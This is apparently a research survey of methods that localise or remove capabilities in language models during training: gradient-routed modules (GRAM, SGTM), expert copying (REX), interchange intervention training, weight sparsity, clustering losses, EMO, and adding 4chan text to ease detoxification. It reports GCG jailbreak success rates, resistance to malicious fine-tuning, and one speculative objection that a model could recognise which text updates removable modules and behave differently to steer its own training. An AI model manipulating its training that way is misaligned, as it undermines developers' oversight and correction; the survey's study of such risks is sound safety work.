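In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, presented a method designed to produce good models both with and without each capability. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Beside the main MLP in each layer, it adds one small MLP for each sensitive subject, and the layer's output is

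h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the main MLP, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each switch mᵢ is 0 or 1. The main MLP is always on. To withhold virology from a user, the developer turns off the virology module.

Three settings control the training:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that text on a sensitive subject updates the shared parameters as well as its own module. Raising it from 0 to 1 in a small model improved general performance from 0.90 to 0.97 of the baseline's level, but performance on supposedly removed subjects also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.
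- Core robustness is the probability that a randomly chosen module is on, and learning, while the model trains on general text. At 0, general performance falls when a module is switched on, because the module has never seen general text. At 1, it falls when all the modules are off, because the main MLP has come to depend on them.
- The auxiliary factor determines how often the model sees each sensitive subject. A factor of 3 triples the frequency.

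Those performance figures are compute ratios. The researchers record how the loss of an ordinary model on each subject falls during training and fit a curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of steps. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss. The compute ratio of another model is

steps needed to reach its loss / steps needed to reach the ordinary model's final loss

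If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and matched the other model at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. An ideal removal would give 0, but even a perfectly filtered model scores well above 0 because general text teaches it grammar and common words that help with every subject.

The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. For one comparison, the researchers pretrained a model on the other 44 topics, froze it and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the four. Another comparison used MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

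| Compute ratio | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

GRAM matched filtering almost exactly, although filtering needed five separate training runs to cover the five combinations of topics. In a further test, when the number of topics with their own modules rose from 4 to 20, general and retained performance stayed roughly constant, but removal became slightly less complete as each module received less text.

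### Adapters do as well when every label is present

The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The Lisp data stood in for a private codebase. Each GRAM module was a tenth as wide as the main MLP, and the adapters had as many parameters as the modules.

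GRAM and the adapters performed about equally well on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. Both nearly matched filtering with a fifth of its training compute, and resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. In a separate comparison at 100 million parameters, replacing GRAM's modules with adapters, or the adapters with small MLPs, made little difference. When and how the additional parameters were trained mattered more than their form.

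This weakens the case for GRAM considerably. Adapters are a standard tool, and a developer can add one for a new subject without repeating pretraining. With complete labels, routing gradients throughout pretraining had no clear benefit in the realistic test. Roland and colleagues point out that their setting suits adapters, since each subject had little text and the model trained on it in a single short phase. Adapters may lack the capacity to learn a much larger body of text.

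Using adapters still requires developers to act before pretraining. The researchers filtered the four sensitive subjects out of the base model's pretraining data, so the comparison is between routing sensitive text during pretraining and withholding it until afterwards. If an adapter were added to an ordinary pretrained model, switching it off would not remove the knowledge, because the main network would already contain it.

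### Missing labels and combined modules

GRAM has an advantage when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method treat unlabelled text as general, so their main networks learned the sensitive subjects from it. GRAM trained on unlabelled text with every module switched on and every parameter trainable. After all the modules were removed, its compute ratio on sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

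The researchers attribute this to absorption but did not test that explanation directly. To make the method work well here, they had to shrink the modules to 1.25% of the ordinary MLP's width. They evaluated only the version with all the modules off, so it is unknown how well these smaller modules retain a subject for trusted users.

The missing labels were also chosen at random, which probably favours GRAM. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as an old paper with unusual terminology or a dangerous method buried in a harmless manual. If no labelled examples resemble those documents, the module may not develop features that help predict them, and absorption should be weaker. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question.

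The other advantage is for users who need several subjects at once. With all four modules on, the 800-million-parameter GRAM model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone. Switching on all four adapters made the comparison model worse in every category. Four independent modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run. A developer can also turn a module partly on to give partial access.

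This result surprised the researchers because GRAM had never trained on labelled text with more than one module active. They have no firm explanation. Core robustness may help, since it trains the network to work even when an active module is irrelevant to the current text. The adapters, in contrast, each learned to correct the frozen model separately, so adding four corrections together may overcorrect it.

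### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million parameters trained on about a billion tokens to five billion parameters trained on 99 billion tokens. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew.

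The improvement is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A falling ratio therefore doesn't mean that a large model with its modules removed knows less about nuclear physics than a small one, which matters if the danger depends on an absolute level of knowledge. The researchers' explanation for the improvement is that a small model learns mostly general features of language, which a filtered model can learn just as well from other text. A larger model also learns facts specific to the subject, which the filtered model lacks.

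At five billion parameters, GRAM's performance on virology, the retained subject, jumped above the trend because the training procedure had changed. Training imitates a large batch by adding up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in an update contained the same kind of text and followed the same routing rule. This weakened what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by showing the models sensitive text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they mixed different kinds of text within each update and made sure that each module received only its own gradients. This fixed the weakened learning, but they kept the extra exposure to sensitive text.

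A check at 200 million parameters supports this account. Switching to mixed updates, without extra exposure, raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed its ratio on removed subjects (0.70 and 0.69). So the jump is not evidence that GRAM retains knowledge better at scale, and the trend for removed knowledge is probably sound. However, both the check and the main experiment at two and five billion parameters used only one run per condition.

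Larger tests of gradient routing have so far taken place after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports using it for reinforcement learning in an 8-billion-parameter model and for supervised fine-tuning in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM both require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) tries to achieve a similar separation in already trained mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

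In each layer, REX copies the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text. It then weakens the originals and continues training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Further loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and runs a light version of RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction.

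Deleting experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Restoring the experts brought accuracy on the biology test back to 80.8%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the public version regained much less of the removed capability than models treated with standard unlearning methods.

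In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copied experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Most of the remaining fall, to 29.6%, came from the RMU step. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts had almost no effect, so the copies contained hazardous knowledge, but a large share of that knowledge had stayed in the original experts and in the parameters that REX keeps frozen. This result gives some support for separating knowledge while a model first learns it. However, nobody has compared REX with GRAM on the same model, and REX has the practical advantage of working on existing models.

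### Entangled capabilities

Confining a subject to a module works only to the extent that the subject can be separated from others. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A narrow forget set therefore leaves most of that knowledge in the model, while a broad one makes the model bad at biology. The experiments show signs of this conflict. The Wikipedia model lost 38% in medicine and related subjects when SGTM removed biology. When researchers used REX to remove hazardous biology, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in the MMLU score, though they make up only 15% of the questions.

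With GRAM's auxiliary spread, more sharing improved the general model but also left more of the sensitive subject in it. A developer can choose the balance, but no setting in the sweep from 0 to 1 avoided the tradeoff. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Anthropic collaborated on GRAM but has not used it in any Claude model.

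Many of the concepts that matter to alignment would be more entangled with other knowledge than virology is. Virology has its own journals and vocabulary, but deceit appears in novels, court reports and history books, and understanding it draws on the same knowledge of other people's beliefs that an assistant needs to explain something clearly. No one has tested whether a model with GRAM modules responds more precisely to alignment training. Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and they leave instruction-tuning such a model to future work.

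### Objections from other researchers

One commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, which discusses the original 2024 method, argued that leading developers will choose whichever method reduces performance least, and that this will usually be filtering. The Wikipedia results support this, since SGTM's general performance was below that of both filtered models. GRAM's was close to an ordinary model's in the 800-million-parameter test, but its developers admit that companies may prefer to avoid the complexity it adds.

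Another commenter expected gradients to pass back through the reserved weights, so that earlier layers would learn the same material. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by discarding the gradients of all ordinary parameters. Unlabelled text can still have this effect, although low leakage in the bilingual models suggests that it was small there. GRAM allows it by design whenever auxiliary spread is above zero.

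A more speculative objection is that a model might try to influence its own training. If it could recognise which text would update only a removable module, it might behave differently on other text and so affect what the permanent parameters learn. No experiment has tested this.

In the forum discussion of GRAM, a reader asked Roland and colleagues whether the method would still be useful once models can learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The same question applies to filtering. They replied that an attacker would then have to supply large amounts of virology in the prompt, which takes compute, and that the developer of a closed model could detect this. The developer of a model with public weights could not, because it cannot see the prompts. Shilov and colleagues likewise expect SGTM to be vulnerable when an attacker supplies the missing information, and they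 recommend using it alongside other safeguards.

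## Training for simple or prescribed circuits

Gradient routing controls only which parameters learn a subject, while other methods try to shape how a network carries out a computation. A circuit is the set of weights and activations that carries out one computation in a network, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. If each behaviour had a small circuit of its own, later training might be able to change one behaviour without disturbing the others.

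Researchers use activation patching to test whether an activation belongs to a circuit. For example, they run the network on a string that opens with a double quote and save one activation. Then they run it on a string that opens with a single quote, but replace the same activation with the saved value. If the network now closes the string with a double quote, that activation influences which mark it chooses. If nothing changes, the activation may be irrelevant, or the network may have a second copy of the information.

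### Training a network to follow a causal model

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned this test into a training objective called interchange intervention training. The developer writes a causal model, which is a short list of the steps the network should follow, and assigns each intermediate step to a group of neurons.

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the causal model first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The first input is (1, 2, 3) and the second is (4, 5, 6). The network runs on both, and the developer copies the neurons assigned to S from the second run into the first. In the causal model, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the answer should be 12. Neither input gives 12 by itself, since their sums are 6 and 15. Training treats 12 as the correct answer for the patched network. The total loss, as *On the Mechanistic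 Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes it, is

L = L_task + λ L_IIT

Here L_IIT adds up the patched network's prediction errors over many pairs of inputs, using the causal model's outputs as the correct answers. If the patched network gives the correct answer, 12, a probability of 0.25, that pair contributes −log 0.25, or 1.39. The gradient flows back through both runs, so training adjusts both how the network computes S and how it uses S.

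Unlike anchoring and probe losses, this loss penalizes a network for using another copy of the concept. If the later layers relied on a second copy of S, the patched network would still output 6, and the loss would stay high. An unused copy could still survive, and the network might come to use it during later training.

A network can also give all the right answers without following the causal model. Geiger and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1:

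h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. The causal model assigns x₁ to h₁ and x₂ to h₂. Taking h₁ from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from (0, 1) should therefore give "true", but the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. The network relied on the small contribution each input makes to the other's neuron. Of the 32 possible swaps, 26 give the right answer, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training step on the failed swap raises the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly lowers the threshold, after which all 32 swaps succeed.

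The first full experiment used images of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. In the test, some digits appeared in positions where they had never appeared during training.

| Training method | Correct test answers | Correct after swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Probe loss | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| New images made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
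| Interchange training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Interchange training and probe loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Interchange training without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The probe loss made each digit linearly readable but did not improve the test result by itself. The last row shows that the improvement came from swapping activations between positions. The swaps gave the later layers digits in positions where they had never received those digits before, which is close to supplying the missing examples.

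Probe losses did better in a second task, where a network followed commands in a small grid world. For unseen combinations involving colour, accuracy was 56% with ordinary training, 77% with a probe loss, 74% with interchange training and 80% with both. On commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, even the combination reached only 26%.

Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Interchange training from the sixth layer onward raised both ordinary and interchange accuracy to nearly 100%. Training on extra examples also gave perfect answers, but interchange accuracy stayed very low, so one could not tell from the answers alone which model followed the prescribed steps.

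The software library *pyvene* (2024) can apply the method to GPT-2, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. No known experiment has applied alignment training to a network already trained this way, or tested whether the prescribed structure makes a later edit more precise.

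Writing the causal model is also an obstacle. A crude causal model of refusal is easy to write, with a variable for whether a request seeks harm that determines whether the language model refuses or helps. The safety bit in the Safe Transformer is close to this. A causal model of deceit would need a variable for what the language model represents as true, and the developer would have to know its value for every training example.

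### Weight-sparse transformers

A developer can instead encourage simple circuits without deciding what they should compute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by removing most of the connections in a network. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They increased the proportion of zeros gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept across many neurons.

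To measure circuit size, the researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible completions, such as a single or a double quote. They counted individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream as nodes, and nonzero weights between nodes as edges. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, or about an 86% probability for the right completion, while they froze every other node at its average activation over the pretraining text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance.

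The circuit for closing quotes has just 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

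Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

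A small circuit also isn't necessarily isolated. The precision of an edit depends on what else the circuit's parts do, which circuit size doesn't measure. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An edit to those components could affect whatever depends on the other 32. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections.

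Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether individual weights can be interpreted. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A weight passed the test if restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule could cover no more than half the text and also had to work on new samples.

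By this test, 15% of the nonzero MLP weights they sampled from the OpenAI model were interpretable. For two models with the same architecture trained on children's stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore helped considerably, but most nonzero weights still had no single short description, even among those with the largest effects.

The closest experiment to an editing test used a sparse model that Gao and colleagues trained alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Linear maps called bridges translated activations between the two. They changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. A similar change meant to make the dense model write a colon had a weaker effect. They didn't report how either change affected unrelated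 text, so the experiment shows that these edits can influence the dense model's output, but not how precise they are.

They propose training a bridged model on a narrow subject such as deception or refusal. This would help developers analyse a finished dense model, but would not shape it in advance. No known experiment has applied alignment training to a weight-sparse model, or compared the side effects of the same edit in sparse and dense models of equal ability.

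### Penalizing connections between clusters

Weight sparsity removes connections wherever they are small. A clusterability loss instead divides the neurons into groups and discourages connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) trained small networks this way with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use the measure

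C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

and train with L = L_task − λC. For example, if two clusters contain one input and one output neuron each, with weights of 2 inside each cluster and 1 between them, C is (4 + 4)/(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. Ordinary training produces little of this structure. In an image classifier, the best division into two clusters that the researchers found gave C = 0.6, when a random one would give 0.5. They therefore assigned neurons to four equal clusters arbitrarily and let training do the rest.

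A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no connections left between clusters. In the image classifier, circuits for recognising each class were on average 61% larger without the loss than with it. But the loss did not make the clusters more specialized. In the image classifiers, they specialized somewhat in particular classes with or without it. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model Gemma on chemistry problems, they found hardly any specialization in either case. In GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster alone usually couldn't make the right prediction.

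This is unsurprising, because the loss rewards separation but does not push any cluster to learn one subject rather than another. Several clusters can each do part of every task and combine their results in the residual stream. Switching off one cluster would then slightly damage many abilities instead of removing a single one. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza) reports a similar result in vision transformers, where a loss that favours spatial locality concentrated the circuits but did not make individual neurons more specific to one concept.

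The earlier *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had more optimistic conclusions, but Golechha withdrew it in July 2025. The later study applied the loss to language models only during fine-tuning, after pretraining had formed their representations. Golechha and colleagues have suggested studying whether modularity gives better control over harmful behaviour, but no known test has followed the clustering with alignment training or measured how precise an edit is.

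### Modules that emerge during pretraining

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that develops specialized modules without subject labels. The method uses the fact that most documents stay on one subject. The router first averages its preferences over a whole document to select a pool of experts, instead of choosing experts for each token independently. Every token in that document must then use experts from the pool. The size of the pool varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with both small and large pools.

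Mixture-of-experts training normally includes a loss that spreads work evenly across experts. When this loss is applied to only a few documents at a time, it pushes the tokens of one document toward different experts. Wang and colleagues wanted those tokens to share experts, so they balanced the work over much larger batches.

They pretrained a model with 14 billion parameters, one billion of them active for each token, on a trillion tokens. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight at a time. The experts formed groups for subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews, whereas those in an otherwise identical standard model grouped around surface features such as prepositions and proper names. The full model scored slightly higher than the standard one on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and slightly lower on four other sets of tests.

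The researchers then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, while the standard model lost more than 10. With an eighth, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15.

Much of this structure can be added late, so a developer could get part of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Wang and colleagues took a standard model that had trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document rule only during the final 50 billion. This model scored 42.3% on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8% with a quarter of them. EMO scored 41.4% with the same number of experts as the reduced model.

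Unlike the designers of the other methods for simple circuits, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned parts of their model. On school-level maths problems, a set of 16 experts reached 28.3% after fine-tuning, about the same as the full model's 27.8%. In a preliminary test, they fine-tuned 32 experts separately and put them back among the other 96. The combined model did better than the original full model but not as well as the 32 experts alone. This is promising for local edits, but the training taught the model tasks rather than intended conduct, and the researchers did not report whether it disturbed unrelated abilities less than fine-tuning a standard model would.

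They also suggest switching off experts for risky subjects, such as parts of biomedicine, but have not tested it. The existing results don't show that it would work, because a quarter of the experts may be enough to answer biology questions even if the other three quarters also contain a good deal of knowledge about biology. Jin and colleagues ran into this problem with Intern-S2. The labelled modules that Roland and colleagues use give a developer more control over what a deletion removes. EMO's document rule needs no labels, but it provides no way to reserve experts for a chosen concept such as deceit.

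## How the amount of training text shapes a concept

Another way to shape a concept is to change how much text about it the model trains on. Developers usually reduce the amount for harmful concepts, and many filter toxic pages out of their pretraining data. Li and colleagues instead added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to the pretraining text of small language models. They expected a model trained on more toxic text to represent toxicity more distinctly, so that developers could later suppress it with less damage to everything else.

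### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i, whose direction is the unit vector vᵢ, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max_{j≠i} |vᵢ · vⱼ|

The absolute value matters because two features at opposite ends of an axis, like red and cyan in the colour autoencoder, interfere with each other as much as two that point the same way.

When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, some entanglement is unavoidable. The squared cosines over all N² ordered pairs, counting each feature paired with itself, add up to at least N²/M. Take away the N self-pairs, which contribute 1 each, and divide by the remaining N(N − 1) pairs, and the average squared cosine is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The largest cosine can't be below the square root of that average, so

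max Eᵢ ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

This is the Welch bound. For 12 features in four dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43. Reaching it would require every pair of features to overlap equally, which is impossible for 12 directions in four dimensions, and the lowest achievable value is 0.5.

The bound applies to the most entangled feature, and a single feature can be much less entangled if the others become more so. Three evenly spread directions in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is perpendicular to the line midway between them, the entanglement of the third drops to 0.17 and that of the other two rises to 0.94. A developer who cares about one concept might accept more entanglement in the others to isolate it.

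### A rare pattern in a toy transformer

Li and colleagues tested whether the amount of data affects entanglement by training four-layer transformers whose residual stream had only four dimensions. The text came from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. They treated the resulting 12 distinct sequences as features. They varied how much text one of the sources contributed and trained ten models on each mixture.

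When a source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share of the training text grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. That average is still far above the theoretical minimum. At 0.8, projecting out one feature removes 64% of the strength of its closest neighbour, so adding text reduced the entanglement of the rare features without separating them cleanly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that geometric bounds limit the possible arrangements of features but don't predict which one training produces.

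Entanglement can also sometimes help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts. When features tend to occur together, the networks can arrange them so that their overlap helps to reconstruct the input. Toxicity in real text occurs alongside insults and anger, so some overlap between these features may be useful to the model, and pretraining may preserve that overlap however much toxic text the developer adds.

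### Adding 4chan to the pretraining text

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean web text constant and increased the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the training data in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

They then fitted a linear probe to each attention head, using 8,960 texts that people had rated for toxicity. On average, the probes were more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one, by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The number of heads with very accurate probes rose more noticeably. The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 6 were toxic for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. The 25% model's list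 includes "Jew" and "Jews" alongside "stupid" and "worst", which suggests that the direction partly encodes whom 4chan abuses. Suppressing it might therefore affect harmless text about the same people.

They steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns give the prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

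| | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicity, clean model | RealToxicity, 10% toxic | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
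| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before any intervention, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, as expected. After every intervention, it was less toxic than the clean model. The DPO result is the most relevant to alignment training. DPO hardly improved on supervised fine-tuning in the clean model, but it cut toxicity substantially in the model trained on 10% 4chan text, at almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning alone benefited very little from the 4chan text.

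The steering rows need more care because the same setting did more damage to the 10% model. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, so the geometric average of the probability it gives the correct next token fell by nearly half, while the clean model's loss rose by 0.28. Weak steering is the fairest comparison because it raised both models' loss by 0.03. At that setting, the 10% model was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen and somewhat less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

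At higher strengths, the 10% model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). In this comparison, the 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 versus 19.8) but has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 versus 13.3). The texts for the probes also came from ToxiGen, so the smaller gain on RealToxicityPrompts is probably the better guide to how the method would perform on unfamiliar prompts.

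More toxic text helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest when the share of toxic text was 10% and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. With DPO, the best share was 10% on one collection and 15% on the other. Li and colleagues don't recommend a particular percentage and expect that developers will have to find their own.

They also attacked four of the models with GCG, a token-search attack like the one Simko and colleagues used. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both the clean model and the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 10% model. The difference is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. Strong steering had also made the 10% model much worse at writing any kind of text, including harmful instructions.

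### Did disentangling cause the improvement?

The experiment shows fairly convincingly that these models became easier to detoxify. It is weaker on why.

The 10% model was also trained on more text altogether, which complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues compared models with equal token counts only on MMLU, the general exam, where scores stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. They did not repeat the steering or DPO tests with equal token counts. The extra training seems unlikely to have helped in general, since the added posts made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. But 4chan differs from the clean corpus in style as well as toxicity, and training on short, informal posts could have helped by itself. Adding the same number of tokens from a polite forum instead would separate the effects of style and toxicity.

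The researchers also measured entanglement only in the toy transformer, not in Olmo. In Olmo they measured probe accuracy, which can rise without the probe's direction moving away from any other. Recognition alone can't explain how well steering works either. When asked directly whether a text was toxic, the models kept improving as the toxic share of the training mixture rose to 25%, but steering worked best at 10%.

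Later research on steering supports this. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied five kinds of simple completion, such as arithmetic and capital cities, in the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2. At a layer just past the middle, a small nonlinear network could recover the right answer from the activations more than 70% of the time for every kind, yet steering there had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where the answer could be decoded directly with the model's own output matrix. Steering tended to work better for concepts that were easier to decode this way, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 pairs of categories.

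Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a different predictor on six chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the squared distance between the average activations for two contrasting sets of answers by the total variance within the sets:

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and each trace (Tr) adds up one set's variance over all dimensions. This ratio correlated at about 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' choices. To find out what the ratio measured, the researchers built artificial activations from features with known directions. The ratio was higher when the estimated direction matched the true one more closely (a rank correlation of 0.91), and it was uncorrelated with the largest overlap between any two features (−0.01).

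On that evidence, toxic text may have helped Li and colleagues mainly by letting them find the toxicity direction more accurately, rather than by separating it from other concepts. But the test doesn't rule out entanglement. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the worst overlap anywhere in the set, which is a poor guide to the overlap of the one feature they were steering. They also measured how much steering changed the intended behaviour, but not its side effects, where the harm from entanglement should appear.

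### How often a fact must appear

The best evidence on frequency itself concerns facts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, took two dozen relations, such as which instrument a musician plays, and asked how well a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and o is the final activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". They estimated the map's parameters, W and b, from eight examples of each relation. They tested the map by using it to edit one subject's activation so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

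The success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and its answer had appeared together in the training text. Nearly all the edits worked once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in pretraining a relation reached the threshold. Below the threshold, a model could still store a fact in a form that was harder to edit. For example, the average star and its constellation had appeared together only 21 times in OLMo-7B's training text. The model still named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits succeeded.

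These correlations come from three models and concern relations between two names, so they may not apply to a toxic tone. If toxicity had a threshold of a few thousand passages, 20 billion tokens of clean web text would probably already contain enough toxic passages to pass it, so the improvement at 10% needs another explanation. For broader traits, other factors matter besides frequency. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering with the "evil" direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, whereas a direction for humour had barely emerged by the end. They attribute the difference to how simple a trait is as well as how common it is.

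### Evidence from other kinds of harmful text

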